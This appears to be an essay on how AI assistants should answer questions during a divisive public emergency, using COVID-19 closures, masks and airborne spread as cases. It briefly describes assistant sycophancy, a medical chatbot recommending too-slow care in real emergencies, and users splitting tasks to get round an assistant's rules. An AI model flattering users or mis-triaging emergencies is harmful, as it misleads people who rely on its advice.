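# How AI Assistants Should Advise During a Divisive Public Emergency

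## The question and three possible answers

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions in conversation. In ordinary times people ask assistants about homework, contracts and rashes. In a public emergency such as a pandemic, they also ask what is true, what they should do and whether the government is right, while the evidence is thin and the public is divided. The company behind an assistant has to decide beforehand whether the assistant should lay out the competing views, pass on the official advice, or say what the evidence seems to support.

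The COVID-19 pandemic is the obvious test case, but no such assistant existed in 2020. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, as CTV News recounts, and by then most governments had lifted their closures. Any claim about how well an assistant would have advised people in the first winter of the pandemic is therefore a reconstruction in hindsight.

### One question, three answers

Suppose it is November 2020 in a small American town. Infections are rising, cold weather is driving people indoors, and the United States has not yet approved a vaccine. The town has just ordered its restaurants to stop serving indoors, and a resident asks, "Is my town right to close its restaurants?"

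Under a policy of balance, the assistant sets out the main competing views without choosing between them. It might answer: "Supporters point out that diners sit close together indoors without masks, and that hospitals need relief now. Opponents reply that people will meet in each other's homes instead, and that owners and staff will lose their income. Which side you find more convincing depends on how you weigh those harms."

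Under deference, the assistant repeats what the responsible official body currently advises. It would say, "The county health department has suspended indoor dining until 15 December because hospital admissions are rising. Takeaway and outdoor service may continue."

Under the last policy, own judgment, the assistant states what it concludes from the evidence: "Indoor dining should probably close if your local hospitals are close to full, because this virus seems to spread best in crowded indoor air. The case for closing outdoor tables would be much weaker. I am unsure how many infections the order will prevent, since some people will gather at home."

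The deferential answer is the most useful of the three for somebody who wants to book a table on Friday, but it does little for the resident, who asked whether the town had decided well and is told only what it decided.

A balanced answer addresses the question but leaves the resident to weigh the two sides. It can also slip into false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. For example, in a *BMJ Open* study reported by HealthDay (2026), chatbots asked about alternatives to chemotherapy often warned that these were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. The evidence on chemotherapy is far more settled than the evidence on restaurants was in late 2020, so balance is easier to justify for the resident than for the cancer patient.

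An assistant that uses its own judgment can give the resident the most help, but it also risks the most harm, because if it misreads the evidence, it misleads everyone who asks. Few real answers will follow one policy throughout. A sensible reply could report the order, estimate the danger of eating indoors and leave the resident to weigh hospital beds against jobs. The choice of policy still matters because it determines which part comes first and what the assistant does when the official line and the evidence conflict.

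### What a live emergency changes

A live emergency is a public danger still under way, in which decisions cannot wait for settled evidence. Researchers have usually tested medical chatbots on a different kind of emergency. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes one such test, in which a team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy gave patient scenarios written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions. The team checked whether the chatbot recommended the level of care that expert clinicians thought right. In 51.6% of the true emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed. The team could measure this bad result because the clinicians had an answer for every case, whereas nobody had such answers for questions about restaurants in November 2020.

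Part of the trouble was that researchers had less than a year of data on the virus. Governments also tended to close restaurants, bars, gyms and theatres at about the same time, which made it hard to isolate the effect of any single closure. New findings kept arriving, and some overturned older ones. A town council could not avoid deciding, because keeping restaurants open for another two months while waiting for better studies would also have been a decision, one that led to some infections and saved some jobs.

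Much of the harm also falls on other people. A diner who catches the virus may pass it to a waiter, who may pass it to their elderly mother, while a closure order takes work away from cooks and dishwashers who still have to pay rent. An assistant can often leave a decision about a person's own health up to that person, but an assistant that treats this matter as the resident's private choice ignores most of the people affected.

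Official advice mixes facts with aims. When a health officer announces that indoor dining must stop, the decision rests on an estimate of how much infection restaurants cause and on a value judgment, perhaps that keeping schools open matters more than indoor dining. The officer may well be better placed than anyone else in the county to make the estimate, but that expertise doesn't settle which aim should come first. An assistant that repeats the whole announcement as science presents a priority as a finding.

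Finally, many people ask the same question in the same week. If one model answers most of a town's questions about the closure, any mistake it makes will appear in all those conversations at once, which engineers call a correlated error. Doctors and newspapers also make mistakes, but different ones, so a reader has some chance of noticing that they disagree. Traditional web searches also exposed disagreement by returning conflicting links. Public Health Post observes that a chatbot replaces those links with a single organised response that seems ready to trust. Experiments on persuasion are needed to measure how far such answers shift opinion.

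### Where an answer comes from

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its information about viruses, hospitals and town councils. To turn the model into an assistant, the developer then has people or other models score its answers and adjusts it so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Much of the assistant's tendency to hedge, point to official sources or agree with the user comes from this second round of training.

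The developer's written rules guide that training. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules in a specification, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. The developer trains the assistant to follow these rules, but the finished assistant may not always follow them.

The company offering the service, which may be the developer or a business that rents the model, then writes a system prompt. This is text that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally never sees. A county health department could build an information service on a commercial model and instruct it to give only the county's guidance. A talk-radio station could give the same model very different instructions. A resident who asked both services about the restaurants might get opposite answers and never learn that they came from the same model.

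Dates matter more in an emergency than at other times. A model's training knowledge stops at a cutoff, usually some months before release. If an assistant like today's had been available in November 2020 with a cutoff in autumn 2019, its training would have contained nothing about COVID-19. A cutoff in March 2020 might have been worse, because American health agencies were then still telling healthy people that they did not need masks. The assistant could have repeated that advice in November without any sign that it was out of date.

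Web search solves part of this problem. The assistant sends a query to a search engine, adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input, and writes an answer from the combined material. In the early months of an emergency, nearly all information specific to that emergency has to come from search, so the answer depends heavily on whether the assistant runs a search and which pages it finds. Under deference, an assistant that doesn't run a fresh search may repeat an order that the county withdrew last week. Balance has a related weakness, because the search results largely determine which views the assistant treats as the main ones.

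*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses "character" to mean an AI system's stable dispositions in situations that involve ambiguity or conflicting considerations. It counts the system prompt and any classifiers (filters that block certain outputs) as part of that character. This definition is sensible because the resident sees only the combined effect of all these parts. It also means that a developer who writes a careful specification controls only part of what the resident reads.

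### How many people ask

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026). The true number may be lower. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and academic researchers acknowledged that they counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts could be counted twice (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two figures should not be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both products.

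Much of this use is already advice of some kind. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that 28.3% of the ChatGPT conversations in the same 2025 study were requests for guidance and 21.3% were requests for information.

The best figures on health come from the US, where KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March, with a margin of error of three percentage points. In the past year, 32% had turned to an AI chatbot for health information or advice, equivalent to more than 80 million people. Far more had used doctors and other professionals (80%) or search engines (68%), but many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, so some of those searchers will have read AI advice without looking for it.

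Among people who had used AI for health, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information, and 19% said a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider. These reasons matter in a public emergency, when people want answers faster and doctors tend to be harder to reach. Only about 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later followed up with a doctor. Among those who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

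Use is also growing. In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Both polls concern health information in general, and neither measured how many people ask an assistant whether a public rule is justified. They do show that people now regularly ask AI tools about health, which was not true of any comparable technology when COVID-19 arrived.

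### Whether the companies have a choice

MacAskill and Davidson argue that competition for users has little direct effect on how assistants behave in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis. A company whose assistant annoys people will normally lose them, but these crises seldom happen, so no company gains or loses customers over its assistant's conduct in one. This leaves developers more room to choose how their assistants behave, and that behavior could matter enormously. Small design changes can therefore cost a developer almost no business and may do a great deal of good.

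They set out the case against their own view. Competition may push companies towards a narrow range of characters, perhaps sycophantic ones that bend their answers towards what the user seems to want. It may instead lead companies to let each user customise the assistant, which would make the developer's choice matter little. Users can also limit the effect of an assistant's character by ignoring answers they dislike, telling it to behave differently, or getting round its rules by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. On this view, differences in character have only a marginal effect on what happens, because people still make the decisions.

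MacAskill and Davidson agree that these constraints are significant but argue that they are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) already differ in meaningful ways, and all of them have found users. People also often come to an assistant without a fixed idea of what they want. For example, someone who asks how to vote but has only weak views might be content with many different responses. The resident with the restaurant question would likewise probably accept any of the three answers above without thinking of switching to another product.

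The argument relies on examples and general reasoning, not on measurements of how competition has affected any assistant. It also fits a pandemic less well than a constitutional crisis. Pandemics are rare, but they last a long time. The World Health Organization kept its COVID-19 emergency declaration in force for more than three years. In that time, users would have learned which assistant agreed with them about masks and schools, some would have switched, and governments would have pressured the companies. Sycophancy is also a problem from the first day, because a developer who rewards agreeable answers in ordinary times will carry that habit into the emergency without anyone choosing to.

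So the freedom that MacAskill and Davidson describe probably exists at first and shrinks as the emergency goes on. They add that the early period matters more because the public has no firm view yet of how an AI system should behave, and the first systems people use will help form one. If assistants spend the opening weeks of the next pandemic reciting official guidance, people may come to see them as a government channel, and a company that wants to change course in the third month will face users who have already decided what its assistant is for.

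## Separating facts, forecasts and values in the question

The question "Is my town right to close its restaurants?" contains several smaller questions. An assistant should first separate them, because it should defer on some, and give a balanced account or use its own judgment on others. School closures are a better example than restaurant closures because researchers have studied their benefits and harms in far more detail.

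### Five parts of one question

A parent in the same town asks in November 2020, "Should our schools close?" That short question may contain any of the following.

| Part | What the parent may want to know | What kind of answer it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Established fact | Have infections in the county risen this month? | A plain statement, with its date and source |
| Uncertain forecast | How many deaths would a four-week closure prevent? | A range, with a level of confidence and the reasons for it |
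| Value judgment | How much lost schooling is one prevented death worth? | An account of which conclusion follows from which priority |
| Legal requirement | Must I send my child to school if it stays open? | The rule now in force, who made it and when it ends |
| Personal decision | Should I keep my child at home to protect a grandparent who lives with us? | Help in applying the facts to this household, with the choice left to the parent |

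One way to separate questions of fact from questions of value is to imagine two people who agree on every number, including those nobody has yet. If they could still disagree, at least part of their dispute is about values. If complete data would end the argument, the question is factual, however angry people are about it. While researchers disagree about what a past measure achieved, estimates of its effect belong with the forecasts, because an assistant can answer both in the same way.

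Deferring to the school board makes the most sense on the legal question. The board has the right to make the rule, so an assistant must report the rule correctly even if the evidence for it is poor. That right does not make the board's forecasts more accurate or oblige the parent to share its priorities.

The assistant can separate facts, forecasts and values before it writes, and it does not have to show all of that work. For example, a parent who only wants to know whether school is open on Monday needs a one-sentence answer.

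### What people knew in 2020

In spring 2020, knowledge about school closures came mainly from models of influenza, which children catch very easily, according to *Early school closures can reduce the first-wave of the COVID-19 pandemic development*, a paper from October 2020. Even for influenza, researchers had not worked out how or when to close schools. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* reports that earlier guidance had recommended closures as a precaution, without enough evidence to support any specific policy. Many of the first studies of the new virus were also based on models. Several of these suggested that closures might not reduce transmission in the community, but later studies using real case data tended to find that they did, according to *Impact of school closures and reopening on COVID-19 caseload*.

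The harm from closing schools was just as hard to predict. Researchers had to estimate learning loss from how pupils did after natural disasters and summer breaks. *Projections of adult skills and the effect of COVID-19* describes one such forecast, in which three months of closure could eventually set a child back by more than a year of learning, although remedial teaching could recover most of the loss.

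Governments in 188 countries closed schools nationwide anyway, affecting more than 1.5 billion children and young people, according to UNESCO figures in *SARS-CoV-2 Circulation in the School Setting*. By March 2021, full and partial closures had disrupted schooling for 25 weeks on average. Some governments had barely prepared. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a questioner asked Gavin Williamson, who was education secretary in 2020, about the lack of any planning for closures by mid-March 2020, when the priority was to keep schools open. Williamson denied "an extraordinary dereliction of duty" but accepted that there had been failures in planning. An assistant that had repeated the government's priority in mid-March, days before the schools closed, would have told parents something they could easily mistake for a forecast.

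By autumn the choice had changed, because schools could now open with masks, distancing and smaller classes. *SARS-CoV-2 infection and transmission in school settings during the second COVID-19 wave* reports little transmission in Berlin schools that November, and calls this hard to reconcile with studies in which closures had substantial effects. One possible explanation is that closing a school also keeps parents at home and so reduces contact between adults. Whether children catch the virus at school and whether closing schools slows the epidemic are therefore separate factual questions, and the answer could be "rarely" to the first and "yes" to the second. Our parent could not yet have read the Berlin results. Direct measurements of lost learning were also scarce, and were still "only just emerging" when *Effects of COVID-19-Related School Closures on Student Achievement* (Hammerstein,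 König and colleagues, 2021) reviewed them almost a year later.

### What researchers found later

Murphy, Lim and colleagues (2023) carried out the broadest review of the effect on transmission, *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19*. They found 104 studies of school closures or reopenings, more than half of which gave strong evidence that closures worked. The size of the effect is much less clear. Researchers often express it as a change in the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. One American study of early 2020 estimated that school closures cut that number by 37%, and another estimated only 10%. If each infected person were infecting 1.5 others, a 37% cut would lower the number to about 0.95 and the outbreak would shrink, but a 10% cut would lower it only to 1.35 and the outbreak would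 keep growing.

Estimates vary this much mainly because schools, like restaurants, seldom closed without other restrictions in place. Murphy and colleagues note that by 30 May 2020, 118 of the 149 countries in one study had closed schools and workplaces, shut down public transport and restricted both gatherings and movement. To isolate the effect of school closures, Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa (2021), in *No causal effect of school closures in Japan*, paired each Japanese municipality that kept its schools open with a similar one that closed them. They found no effect on the spread of the virus in spring 2020. Their method isolates the effect of closures better than most, but the study covers only one country in one season. A 90-country study reviewed by Murphy and colleagues found no significant effect in the first wave but significant reductions in cases in the second and third.

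Researchers have not agreed on how many deaths school closures averted. In one American study, each day of delay between a county's first case and the closing of its schools was associated with 1.5% to 2.4% more deaths per head. Counties that closed schools early may also have acted early in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of closing schools alone. *A dashboard for the evaluation of the effect of school closures*, a review of effects on children and parents, reports moderate evidence that first-wave closures reduced infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The Royal Society's *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023) makes a more confident claim, but about combinations of measures. A combination can work very well even if closing schools was not a necessary part of it.

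Learning loss is easier to measure, because many schools test pupils every year. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries. On average, pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.17. Pupils normally gain about 0.4 standard deviations in a school year, so the loss was about 35% of a year's learning. It appeared early, had not shrunk two and a half years into the pandemic, and was larger for children from poorer families.

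Other teams found similar or somewhat larger losses. *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023) put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, and *A meta-analysis of students' academic learning losses* (2025), which covers 103 studies in 45 countries, put it at 0.20. Estimates of the equivalent school time vary more than the test results do. *COVID-19, School Closures, and Student Learning Outcomes*, by Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos, measured a fall of 0.14 standard deviations in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and equated it with seven months of learning. Betthäuser and colleagues equated the same fall with about half as much time, probably because the two teams assumed different rates of normal progress. An assistant that quotes "seven months" or "a third of a year" should therefore also give the loss in standard deviations.

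These numbers reflect the whole pandemic, which brought illness, quarantine and family stress as well as school closures. Betthäuser and colleagues had planned to compare pupils whose schools closed for different lengths of time, but the data were too coarse. Jakubowski and colleagues found bigger losses where closures lasted longer, which suggests that the closures caused a good part of the damage. *Learning Loss and Recovery from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review by Dela Cruz, Adona and colleagues that covers more developing countries than developed ones, links a year of closure to a loss of 1.1 years of learning, which falls to 0.5 years once schools reopen.

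How long the damage lasts is still in dispute. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that 15-year-olds in most industrialised countries read worse in the 2025 PISA tests than their predecessors had three years earlier, although those in the United Kingdom held steady. The teachers' federation Education International (2026), in *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage*, points to shorter attention spans, excessive use of AI and a lack of teachers. The literacy researcher Shanahan (2026), in *Reading Achievement and the Long Tail of the Pandemic*, thinks the pandemic is the main cause, partly because many pupils never returned to regular attendance.

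Some of the disagreement in 2020 would have remained even if all of this research had been available. School closures mainly protected older people and mainly harmed children, so any decision about them implied a view of what the young owe the old. They also harmed poor children more than rich ones. Children lost more than learning, too. CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing on children's rights, recounts the inquiry's finding that closing schools exposed children to greater harm at home. People who agreed on all of these effects could still disagree about which mattered most, and about how cautious to be while the evidence was missing. The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, which called for people at low risk to resume normal life, combined forecasts with a judgment about whose losses should count most.

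### Working out which disagreement matters

An example with invented figures shows how to tell whether a dispute is about evidence or values. A region has 100,000 pupils. Closing its schools would prevent between 5 and 50 deaths, but each pupil would lose four weeks of learning. Each person saved would gain 10 years of good health.

To compare the two sides, someone has to decide how many healthy life-years a week of one pupil's learning is worth. Call that value *v*, and call the number of deaths averted *D*. Then:

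- benefit of closing = 10 × *D* life-years
- cost of closing = 100,000 × 4 × *v* = 400,000 × *v* life-years
- closing pays when *D* is greater than 40,000 × *v*

If *v* is 0.001, a week of school is worth about nine hours of healthy life. The lost schooling is then worth 400 life-years, so closing schools does more good than harm only if it averts more than 40 deaths. The forecast runs from 5 to 50, so the answer depends on the true figure. If every number in that range is equally likely, the closure will avert 27.5 deaths on average, which is worth 275 life-years, and the region should keep its schools open. But there is a roughly one in five chance that the true figure is above 40, so a good study could reverse the decision.

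If *v* is 0.0001, a week of school is worth a little under an hour of healthy life. The harm from closing falls to 40 life-years, and closing does more good than harm if it averts more than 4 deaths. Even the lowest forecast is 5, so closing is right across the whole range of forecasts, and better evidence on transmission would not change the decision.

More generally, the evidence affects the decision only when *v* lies between 0.000125 and 0.00125, or between about one hour and eleven hours of healthy life for each week of school. Below an hour, closing schools is worthwhile on every forecast in the range, and above eleven hours it is worthwhile on none. An assistant could tell the parent this without choosing a value itself. Two neighbours who have argued for weeks about infection studies might discover that no such study will resolve their disagreement, because one values a week of school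 at half an hour of healthy life and the other at two days.

The calculation leaves out abuse at home, parents' lost wages and illness among survivors. It also assumes that pupils never catch up. If they recovered half of the lost learning, as the review by Dela Cruz and colleagues suggests might happen after reopening, the loss at *v* = 0.001 would fall to 200 life-years, and closing would save more life-years than it lost if it prevented more than 20 deaths. Adding up life-years also involves a value judgment, because it treats a loss spread thinly over 100,000 children as equal to the same total concentrated in a few deaths. Many people reject that without making any arithmetical mistake. An official deciding for the whole region would need a fuller account, but the simple version is enough to show a parent where the disagreement lies.

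### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

The sorting assumes that somebody can say when a forecast has become an established fact. Philosophers of science have long argued that this judgment itself involves values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence.

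The philosopher Carl Hempel named this problem inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates it with laboratory studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in animals. Researchers must choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals will count as a real effect. In a given experiment, a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives, which make a safe chemical look dangerous, but more false negatives, which make a dangerous one look safe. For Douglas, the harm a mistake would cause is a legitimate reason to ask for more proof or less, but wanting something to be true, such as that school closures work, is not evidence for it.

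For school closures, a false positive means that children lose weeks of learning for nothing, and a false negative means that people die whom a closure would have saved. Two epidemiologists who weigh these errors differently could read the same 104 studies and agree on every estimate, yet one might write that "closures work" and the other that "there is no good evidence that closures work". Values can also enter through the rules for grading studies. Murphy and colleagues used GRADE, a common system that gives randomised trials a high starting rating and observational studies a low one. Most of the evidence on distancing measures rates as low or very low under GRADE, but Murphy and colleagues point out that good randomised trials are infeasible for many of these measures. A town that refused to act without high-certainty evidence would hardly ever close anything, and some people would be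 harmed as a result.

The obvious reply is that scientists, and assistants, should only report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. Richard Jeffrey made this objection in the 1950s. Rudner had already considered a version of it and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that 70% is the right figure. Isaac Levi later objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute either objection. Douglas's own reply is more practical: people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative, and scientists make many risky choices early on, in their methods and in how they classify data, where no decision-maker sees them.

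A developer does not have to settle this dispute, because most of the difficulty goes away when the assistant states its value judgments openly. Jeffrey's advice is sound, though it does not remove every value judgment. "Estimates for the United States run from 10% to 37%, and the evidence is weak" leaves much less room for hidden values than "closures work" does. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about which value judgments they were making, and an assistant can do that in a sentence: "I think the evidence is strong enough to justify masks in classrooms, which are a small burden, but too weak by itself to justify closing schools for months." A reader who fears deaths more than lost learning can then accept weaker evidence for closing schools.

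Experimental evidence also supports labelling the value part. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same accurate facts in different moral frames. The framing changed how much people wanted to spend (*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*).

### How the sorting goes wrong

One common error is to present a value choice as science. British decision-makers spoke so often of "following the science" in 2020 that the BBC called the phrase a mantra in its November 2025 coverage of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report. Ministers could use science to estimate how fast infections would grow, but how many deaths to accept in order to keep schools open was a value choice. Even careful documents can mix the two. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* defends the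 lockdown of March 2020 because the virus would otherwise have spread fast enough to cause an "unacceptable loss of life". The loss of life is a forecast, but calling it "unacceptable" is a judgment, which is easy to miss because most people would share it. An assistant that passes on such a sentence should give the forecast with its uncertainty and attribute the judgment to the inquiry.

The opposite error is to dismiss a factual question as opinion. An assistant that tells a parent today that "views differ on whether the pandemic set back children's learning" creates false balance, because several large meta-analyses have found that it did. This error is a likely side effect of training assistants to stay neutral on party politics, which developers have good reasons to do. School closures became a partisan issue in many countries, so an assistant that recognises political topics by their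 vocabulary may treat every question about closures as a question of values.

Both errors are easy to make in many disputes. In August 2020 the British government subsidised restaurant meals under a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the inquiry that the scheme was "highly likely" to have fuelled deaths, according to the BBC. Rishi Sunak, who introduced it as finance minister, replied that it had prevented "devastating" job losses and had not caused the second wave. How many infections the scheme caused and how many jobs it saved are factual questions, even if the answers are uncertain. Vallance and Sunak could both be right, because a scheme can add to a wave of infections without causing it. Whether the jobs were worth the infections is a value judgment. If a user asks whether the scheme was a mistake and the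 assistant answers only that experts and politicians disagree, it withholds useful evidence. If it answers that science has shown the scheme was a mistake, it makes the value judgment for the user.

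## How much weight to give official guidance

After an assistant separates the factual parts of a question from the rest, it must decide whom to believe about the facts. The obvious choice is the official body in charge, and the case for deferring to it is better than its critics usually admit. That case has three premises, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

### The case for deference

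The first premise is that officials know more. A national health agency receives hospital and laboratory reports before they are published and employs people who have spent their careers studying epidemics. An assistant can read more published studies than any official, but in the first weeks of an outbreak much of the important data is unpublished. The premise is usually true, although an agency's expertise can be narrower than its responsibilities. Specialists in hospital infection control may know little about how small particles move through air, and that gap mattered in 2020.

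The second premise is that some precautions work only if people follow the same ones. If employers, schools and clinics count isolation days differently, infected people will return to some of these places too early, even if each way of counting is sensible. An imperfect rule that nearly everyone follows can protect more people than three better rules each followed by a third of the public. This is a good reason to follow the rule, but it does not show that its number of days is correct.

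The third premise is that laypeople who second-guess experts usually do worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 44 out of 100 questions, and the official will be right on 32 of those. A layperson who always follows the official will get 80 questions right, but only 70 if they override the official in a random half of the disagreements. Overriding helps only if the layperson can pick out the disagreements in which the official is probably wrong.

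In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could judge experts. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thought that track records might be the most useful, because a novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens on time. He also warned against relying only on the number of experts who agree, because if ten experts would repeat whatever their leader said, their agreement adds nothing to the leader's own opinion.

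Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the best-known account of when to let an authority's view replace one's own. Raz argues that an authority is legitimate for a person if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding each case alone would. The directive should then replace the person's own reasons, because weighing those reasons again would bring back the errors that following the authority avoids, as the arithmetic above illustrates. Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

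Raz set limits to this, arguing that authority varies from person to person. An expert pharmacologist may have no reason to accept the government's view of a drug's safety, even if most of the public has one. Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anybody can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. But the total could also be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redid the sum.

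Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set their own reasons aside cannot recognise an outrageous claim. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word counts for a great deal but never replaces all other reasons. Her view is safer for an assistant, because an assistant that copies an agency repeats the agency's mistakes in every conversation. But the arithmetic still applies, and assistants should overrule officials only when they can point to a specific fault. Most of these faults will be clear mistakes in Raz's sense, such as a claim much stronger than the studies behind it support.

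### Following a rule while doubting the reason for it

The second premise supports practical authority, which is a body's right to set rules that people must follow whatever they believe. The other two concern epistemic authority, which is a source's claim to be believed because it is more likely than the listener to be right. A county health department has practical authority by law but has to earn epistemic authority, and it may deserve to be believed about hospital admissions but not about outdoor tables.

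In spring 2020 the British government told people to stay two metres apart, while the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended at least one metre. An assistant advising someone in London should have given two metres as the British rule. It could have added that the WHO's figure was lower and that the virus could spread beyond both distances.

An assistant can therefore tell the resident, "The order closes indoor dining until 15 December, and you have to follow it. I think the evidence for also closing outdoor tables is weak." Some officials would worry that the second sentence undermines the first, and for a few readers it may. But concealing a doubt is also risky, because people who later find out may stop believing the assistant about other things, as the dispute over masks suggests.

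### Masks, February to April 2020

On 27 February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it did not recommend face masks for the public. Two days later Jerome Adams, the Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said in a television interview that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask."

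The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings in shops and other places where people could not easily keep their distance. It asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter out most fine particles) to health workers. The WHO did not recommend masks for the general public in such places until 5 June.

By February, researchers had run randomised trials of masks against influenza in households and student residences. Most found no clear benefit, but many were small and many participants did not wear their masks consistently. Adams could accurately have said that nobody knew whether masks protected the public from the new virus. Instead, he treated the lack of proof that masks worked as proof that they didn't, so his statement was too strong on the day it appeared, whatever later studies found.

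Some of the April reversal was a proper response to new evidence. Officials had assumed that people spread the virus mainly when they had symptoms. On 27 March the CDC published an investigation of a nursing home near Seattle where 13 of the 23 residents who tested positive had no symptoms when tested. If people could not tell they were infected, asking only the sick to wear masks would miss many who might be spreading the virus.

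The advice was also meant to save masks for hospitals. Adams had said so in the original message, and Fauci confirmed in a June interview that officials had been worried about the shortage. This was a good aim, and officials could have stated it separately: "We don't know whether masks will help you, but nurses need them more, so please leave them in the shops."

Readers could see the problem without medical training. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in the *New York Times* on 17 March that people would wonder why useless masks were so important for doctors. This is partly because nurses are exposed to far more virus than shoppers are and learn to fit respirators properly, but official messages seldom included this explanation. An assistant could have noticed the tension on 1 March and replied, "US officials advise against masks, partly because hospitals are short of them. Trials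 have neither shown a clear benefit nor ruled one out. A homemade covering may help a little and doesn't reduce hospital supplies."

That answer would have held up fairly well. In a later trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues found that promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11%, while a Danish trial found no statistically significant protection for the wearer. An assistant that responded to the reversal by calling masks highly effective would also have gone beyond the evidence.

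### Airborne spread, March 2020 to December 2021

On 28 March 2020 the WHO wrote on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. In a scientific brief the next day, it accepted that some hospital procedures might make the virus airborne, but noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. The lack of such reports was weak support for a flat denial, because investigators who mainly trace close contacts are unlikely to find infections that happened across a room.

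Some evidence already pointed the other way. On 17 March, van Doremalen and colleagues had reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus could remain infectious in fine airborne particles for three hours, although they had produced the particles with laboratory equipment. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington, and 53 of them became confirmed or probable cases. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the outbreak on 29 March. This evidence did not prove that airborne spread was common, but it was enough to make calling "NOT airborne" a "FACT" indefensible.

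The WHO changed its position in small steps. In early July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health bodies to recognise airborne spread. Three days later the WHO said it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it stated that the virus could spread that way, but its public guidance did not apply the word "airborne" to ordinary transmission until December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist during most of the pandemic, later told *Science* she regretted that the WHO had not called the virus airborne much earlier.

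This advice may also have served another aim, though that is less clear than it was for masks. In hospitals, calling a disease airborne normally means that staff need respirators and patients need specially ventilated rooms, and both were scarce. Some critics believe this made the WHO reluctant to call the disease airborne. Another explanation, which would again involve inductive risk, is that the WHO's advisers demanded much stronger proof for airborne spread than they had ever demanded for droplets.

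The mistake mattered because people who think a virus travels only in heavy droplets will wipe tables and keep their distance, but may not open a window. Opening a window takes little effort, so an assistant could have recommended it in March 2020 without claiming that airborne spread was certain.

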